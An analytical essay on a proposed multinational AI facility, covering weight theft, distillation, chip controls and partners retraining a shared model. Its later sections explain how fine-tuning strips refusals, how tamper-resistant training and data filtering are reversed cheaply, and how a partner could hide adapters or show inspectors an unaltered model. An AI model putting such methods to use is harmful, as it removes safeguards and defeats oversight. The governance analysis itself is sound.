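If a project needs six months of experiments, limited by available computing, and six months of other work, a stolen model that makes the other work three times as fast would cut the total from twelve months to eight. If the best open-weight model would have made that work twice as fast, the project would have taken nine months without the theft, so the theft saves one month. Even a stolen model that worked infinitely fast couldn't bring the total below six months unless it also found ways to do the experiments with less computing.

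These numbers are invented, and the result would change if the stolen model could do research that the open model could not do at all. The stolen model would then be most valuable to a state with a large cluster and good researchers, which describes the United States and China better than any of the smaller partners. But the rightful owners would have the same model and probably more chips, so their research would speed up too.

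### Distillation: learning from the answers

A rival can also gain from a model without having its weights. It can use distillation, which means training a second model, called the student, on the first model's answers. The student has different weights but learns to behave like the original.

A student learns more from each answer if its developer has the teacher's weights. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give Canberra 95%, Sydney 4% and everything else 1%. Someone with the weights can read all these probabilities and train the student to match them, by adjusting its own probabilities *q* to make

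−Σ *p* log *q*

as small as possible, where *p* is the teacher's probability for each token and the sum covers all of them. The student then also learns that Sydney is the likeliest mistake. Someone using an ordinary interface may see only the word "Canberra".

Even so, a model's answers are valuable. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

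Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders can't check its logs. The Decoder notes that DeepSeek's later report on V4 does not confirm the widespread suspicion that the company distils GPT or Claude, but a company that had done so would be unlikely to disclose it. The report is also vague about the sources of the training data.

Distillation appears to be cheap, but it doesn't appear to explain everything these companies have achieved. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of answers, which is only a guess, all 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens and cost $800,000 at $25 per million tokens. DeepSeek's share would be 300 million tokens, while The Decoder reports that V4 Pro trained on 33 trillion. So few tokens could teach a model a particular skill or style of reasoning, but not most of what it knows.

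| | Distillation | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival gets | Answers for training its own model | The whole model |
| What it needs first | A decent model and chips to train it | Enough chips for one copy |
| Which abilities it gains | Those its questions bring out, often in weaker form | All of them, including any the owner has not released |
| What may give it away | Unusual patterns of queries | A large transfer, or a line in an access log |
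| When a better model appears | It can send new questions | It has to steal again |

For a joint facility, this means that central custody doesn't keep the model's abilities from the partners. Under the quota described earlier, a partner with a tenth of 10,000 chips could receive up to 500,000 tokens a second. At that speed it would collect 32 billion tokens in

32 × 10⁹ ÷ 500,000 = 64,000 seconds, or about 18 hours,

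without opening a single false account. It could then train an open-weight model on them. For a model the size of Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, this would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Even the strict treaty proposed by MIRI's team would allow that without approval.

The custodian could look for questions that suggest distillation, but a health ministry preparing thousands of training examples for its doctors might ask similar ones. Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no known, reliable way to protect a deployed model against distillation. The custodian could still slow it by keeping the newest model for approved tasks and giving the partners an older one for daily use.

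### When control of chips is enough

If a copy is worth little without chips, the partners might watch the chips instead of guarding the file. This would work best against uses that need many copies, such as automating much of an economy or running thousands of AI researchers. A state can't easily hide the equipment for that, and the same chips could also train a model. Training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens took about

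6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations,

leaving out its later training. The 4,000 chips needed for a thousand copies of Mistral Large 4 could do this in about nine days, if each managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Inspectors looking for secret training would therefore have good reason to visit such a site anyway.

The four chips needed to run one copy would take 24 years to do the same training, so the same inspectors would probably ignore them. Scher and Thiergart describe a promising way to prevent secret training, but it would do little to stop a state from running a stolen model. Governments could divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could not efficiently join a large training run, but it could still answer queries, using 16 to 32 copies of Mistral Large 4.

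To control how many copies a state runs, inspectors would need to know where its chips are. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres, because few companies make chips. Inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras. Later, they might verify a chip's location by having it reply to several servers using a secret key. Given the speed of light in optical fibre, a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. But if someone extracted the key, another machine could reply in the chip's place. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both verifying chips' locations and preventing model theft as unsolved problems, so the partners can't yet rely on either.

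Chip controls would also come late for many states. If each copy of Mistral Large 4 runs on 16 H100s, the six G7 members other than the United States together had enough chips in October 2025 to run almost 5,000 copies. To limit what a partner could do with a stolen copy, inspectors would have to monitor its existing chips as well as new deliveries, and make sure that it wasn't renting chips abroad.

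A state also has a wider choice of chips for running a model than for training one. In the blog post *DeepSeek V4*, zerofuturetech says that DeepSeek tested V4's inference on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's, but concludes that it almost certainly trained the model on Nvidia's. If so, American export controls would do more to stop China from training a frontier model than from running a stolen one.

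Controlling chips helps least when a single copy can do the damage. Lautier reports that outside developers have compressed Mistral Large 4 to 302–378 gigabytes, small enough to run on an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. A small group looking for flaws in a power company's software might need only one such computer, and no inspector could keep track of them all. Nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses when compressed.

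Such a group would also avoid the custodian's refusals. Tom's Hardware reports that the preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 82% on a test of finding, reproducing and fixing software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, apparently because they refused the tasks. Astra scored highest of the models listed on another test in the same index, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain its 0%. A partner with its own copy of such a model could retrain it to stop refusing.

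Chip control also would not protect the allies from the United States, which by the same estimate had enough chips to run about 67,000 copies. If the United States seized the weights, the Netherlands could withhold the machines that chipmakers need to make future generations of chips, but the chips already in American data centres could keep running the model for years.

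## Can a partner retrain the model for its own purposes?

While the joint facility trains a model, the partners can decide together what training data to use, which requests the model should refuse and how to test it. A partner that can fine-tune the finished model may be able to reverse some of those decisions alone. Anyone who holds the weights can remove a refusal with little computing. Restoring knowledge that the partners left out of the training data also requires the missing data, and teaching the model a new military or intelligence skill may take far more computing.

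### Ways to change a finished model

Full fine-tuning continues the original training on new examples and can adjust every weight. It needs a lot of memory because the chips must store, along with each weight, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with one trillion parameters would need about 16 terabytes, or the memory of 84 B200 chips.

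Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, need much less. A model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds a correction, so that the model computes with

W + BA,

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts all

8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864

of its weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, training adjusts only

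(8,192 × 16) + (16 × 8,192) = 262,144

numbers, 1/256 as many. The chips still have to hold the original weights, but at two bytes each these fit on 11 B200s. If every matrix shrank in the same proportion, the adapter for the whole model would take up about 8 gigabytes, and it would be useless without the original weights. An adapter can't change a matrix as freely as full fine-tuning can, so it suits a narrow task better than a large body of new knowledge.

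Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. It works best where a computer can do the grading, as in mathematics and programming. A partner that wanted to teach the model to plan air defences would need a good simulator or many hours of grading by officers.

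### What retraining costs

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a paper on combining AI test scores, puts the price of computing at about $3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ per operation, so training a model with 4 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens costs about $26,000. The table uses the same price for a model with one trillion parameters. The assumed hardware is 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed. The reinforcement learning example is invented and has 100,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each and 5,000 tokens per attempt.

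| Type of training | Operations | Computing cost | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run on 15.6 trillion tokens | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | $320 million | 7.4 years |
| Reinforcement learning on 100,000 tasks | 6.4 × 10²² | $220,000 | 44 hours |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | $2,000 | 25 minutes |

These costs exclude salaries, data and failed experiments. Reinforcement learning would also cost more than the table shows, because chips work less efficiently when they generate answers. Even so, either cost would be negligible for a partner that had paid $2.3 billion for its share of the facility.

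Retraining can also be a much bigger job. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued the model's basic training on a large collection of mostly code, then fine-tuned it on coding tasks and finished with reinforcement learning. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the original, and the rest into Cursor's training. Cursor says its own training made up 85% of the computing for Composer 2.5, which also started from Kimi K2.5.

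Cursor therefore first spent about three times as much computing on retraining as Moonshot AI had spent on the original model, and later nearly six times as much. Kimi K2, an earlier version, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations before its later training. If K2.5 took at least as many, Composer 2 needed another 9 × 10²⁴, which would take the table's 1,000 chips about 260 days.

Cursor's figures suggest that the later stage is taking a growing share of the computing. But Cursor could download its starting model, and a developer that pays for both stages may divide its budget differently. Research has not settled the best division. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training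 Pipelines* (2026) found that this share rises and then falls as the budget grows, and that the original training always gets the largest share. The first result comes from models more than a thousand times smaller than a frontier model, and the second from a simplified mathematical model.

If the later stage of training keeps growing, the partners will need to do it together too. If the project stopped after the first stage and handed out the weights, each partner could decide for itself what the model refused and which skills it developed further.

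### Removing a refusal

A developer usually teaches a model to refuse requests after the model has learned most of what it knows. This training changes how the model responds but leaves much of its knowledge in the weights, so more training can bring that knowledge back into use.

OpenAI tested retraining on gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model's weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that additional training reduced the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero. The retrained model still did as well as before on a difficult science test.

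Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent a partner from retraining the model. In one well-known method, TAR, the developer simulates retraining attempts and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. Designers of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (individual adjustments of the weights). *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found the best defences withstood only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

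Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama model with added defences such as TAR. Each of the 21 became much more likely to answer harmful requests after at least one form of tampering, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. These models had at most about 8 billion parameters, but the much larger gpt-oss-120b also stopped refusing harmful requests.

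A partner may also weaken the model's refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless material had this effect. A health ministry that fine-tuned the model only to write better discharge letters could end up with one that answered questions about nerve agents, and might not find out unless somebody retested it.

### Restoring missing knowledge

The partners could instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used fairly harmless biology questions as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A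 milder version used a small language model to recheck flagged documents in the last training stage and keep the harmless ones. This checking added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one of the two main tests of the missing knowledge, and about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. They resisted retraining on up to 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, so filtering offers some protection against the ministry's accident.

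But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data. The computing comes to

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 305 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or about $43 at the price used above. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat the 305 million tokens as roughly what it takes to reverse the filter, and put the cost at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data. For a model with one trillion parameters, training on the same text would cost about $6,000. A larger model might need much more text, but even a hundred times as much would cost only about $600,000.

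Maiwald and colleagues found the same weakness in their own experiments on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out proteins from viruses made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Retraining on the missing sequences restored performance. This cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

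Getting the data may be harder than getting the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless biology material and the test questions cost over $200,000 to assemble, and that dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. That could stop a small group, but a state with a biodefence laboratory may already have such material, and it employs people who can tell which of it is correct. Filtering the training data therefore protects the partners less against one another than against a thief with no laboratory.

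Better data filters may help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for frontier models, though a trillion-parameter model would be more than 500 times larger than their largest.

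But the filter has to be strict. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and was trained without this reduction. If a subject appears in many documents, a model can apparently learn it from half of them.

A filter also does not stop a user from putting the missing facts into the query. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models short passages that contained the answers, and the models used them well. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, blocked this use of supplied passages, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood both retraining and supplied passages.

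The facility could make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let the model consult a database of sensitive facts only when it is working for trusted users. Developers are also experimenting with training that concentrates knowledge of a dangerous subject in a small set of weights, which they can remove before release. The partners could then distribute the reduced model and keep the complete one at the facility.

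Filtering works on facts but does not reliably remove tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or compliant, whereas it can learn a technical fact only from the few documents that contain it. For example, if the partners want the model to refuse to help with domestic surveillance, they can't filter out everything it might use, because reading and summarising messages is part of ordinary office work.

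### Adding a new skill

Wallace and colleagues also tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible. They imagined an attacker who had good engineers and a computing budget of at least $1 million but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which were probably better than those most attackers would have.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had learned to search the web better. The hacking scores hardly changed. The model solved slightly more of the professional-level contest problems, but the difference could have been due to chance. It failed every exercise on a simulated computer network unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues think more training helped so little with hacking because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to use tools and carry out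 long tasks. Most of its remaining mistakes were general ones, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's safety advisers reviewed these tests. They concluded that the retrained model did not reach the level OpenAI calls High, at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to release the model, although the non-profit SecureBio helped with some of the biology tests.

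The result is reassuring about gpt-oss-120b, but less so about a joint facility's model. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss-120b was on average weaker than o3, OpenAI's own closed model of the time. The preview of Mistral Large 4 was already good at finding and fixing software flaws. A partner with a model that strong might not need to add hacking skills, only to remove any refusals.

Other skills depend on data that only the partner has. An intelligence service might train the model on years of intercepted messages and its analysts' notes, and an air force on radar recordings of its rivals' aircraft. The facility can't filter out material it never had. Tamper-resistant training wouldn't help much either, since it is meant to keep the model refusing harmful requests, and sorting radar signals looks like any other technical task. Composer shows what a company with good data and enough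 chips can do with somebody else's model. To prevent a partner from doing the same for its armed forces, the others would have to control the weights or the machines.

### Rules for partners and what inspectors would see

A joint agreement could ban fine-tuning, allow it only inside the facility, or leave it to licensed holders.

| Rule | What an inspector could observe | What would remain hidden |
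|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Whether the declared weights have changed, and how the declared model answers test questions | Adapters in separate files, undeclared copies, and the use of private documents in queries |
| Fine-tuning only inside the facility, which keeps the changed weights | The training data, every run, and the altered model's behaviour | The purpose of harmless-looking data, and what the partner does with the answers |
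| Free fine-tuning by licensed holders | Registered chips, their use, and the data and models that holders declare | The content of short or undeclared runs, and models on unregistered machines |

A ban on retraining is easy to enforce on partners that have only query access, but those partners would still have to watch the custodian. The secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose would help because it would run a model without letting anyone alter it.

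If the partners have their own copies, inspectors could check each file's hash, a short number computed from the whole file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash. But a partner that used an adapter could keep it in a separate file, so the original file's hash would still match. Inspectors could also put test questions to the model, but the partner might show them the original version and use the altered one after they left.

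The ban would also be unpopular. A hospital can meet many of its needs by supplying its own documents with each query, but a ministry that wants a model to work well in a less common language may need to retrain it. A partner that could not adapt the joint model might adapt an open-weight one instead, and the other partners would have no say in that.

Under the next rule, a partner would send its data to the facility, which would do the training and store the result. LoRA suits this well because nine adapters of 8 gigabytes each would add only 72 gigabytes to the 2-terabyte original, and the facility could load the right one when a partner sent a query. Inspectors could read the data, repeat the safety tests on each altered model and delete an adapter that failed. They would be much more likely to catch the ministry's accident than inspectors who visited a licensed holder twice a year.

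Checking the training data and testing the altered model would not catch everything. Hossain and colleagues describe research in which training data passed a company's checks but still made the model behave harmfully. Test questions can also miss a behaviour that appears only in response to an unusual phrase. The facility would do better to test the altered model widely than to rely on reading the data.

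Partners may also refuse to send the facility their training data. A defence ministry that hesitates to let a foreign custodian log its queries is unlikely to hand over its intercepted messages. Confidential computing might let the facility train on encrypted data that its staff couldn't read, but the inspectors couldn't read it either. They would have only the retrained model to examine, and the partner might object to that too, because the model's answers could reveal what it had learned.

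Someone would also have to approve each request. If fine-tuning counted as ordinary business under Forethought's plan, the United States could use its majority to approve an adapter for its own intelligence agencies and turn down a similar request from Germany. The partners could avoid this by agreeing in advance on tests for altered models and approving any model that passes.

If licensed holders could fine-tune the model freely, inspectors would mainly see how heavily the chips were being used. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late reply suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the holder's secrets but also hides the purpose of the training.

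Such checks would probably reveal a project the size of Composer 2, which would keep 1,000 chips busy for most of a year. They might reveal the 44 hours of reinforcement learning in the table, but would probably not reveal a 25-minute run. Even if the inspectors caught a run that short, they would need to know what was in the data, because the licence would allow fine-tuning, and the holder could show them a harmless set.

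The partners could also require a holder to keep the starting weights, data and intermediate results of every declared run, so that inspectors could repeat a small part of it and compare the results. This would be good evidence that the declared run took place, but it would not show whether the holder later used the same chips for a second, undeclared run.

Fine-tuning inside the facility looks like the best of these rules for hospitals, schools and most companies. They could adapt the model while the partners kept some say in the result. Armed forces and intelligence services are the most likely to refuse this rule, but theirs are the retrained models that the other partners would most want to inspect.
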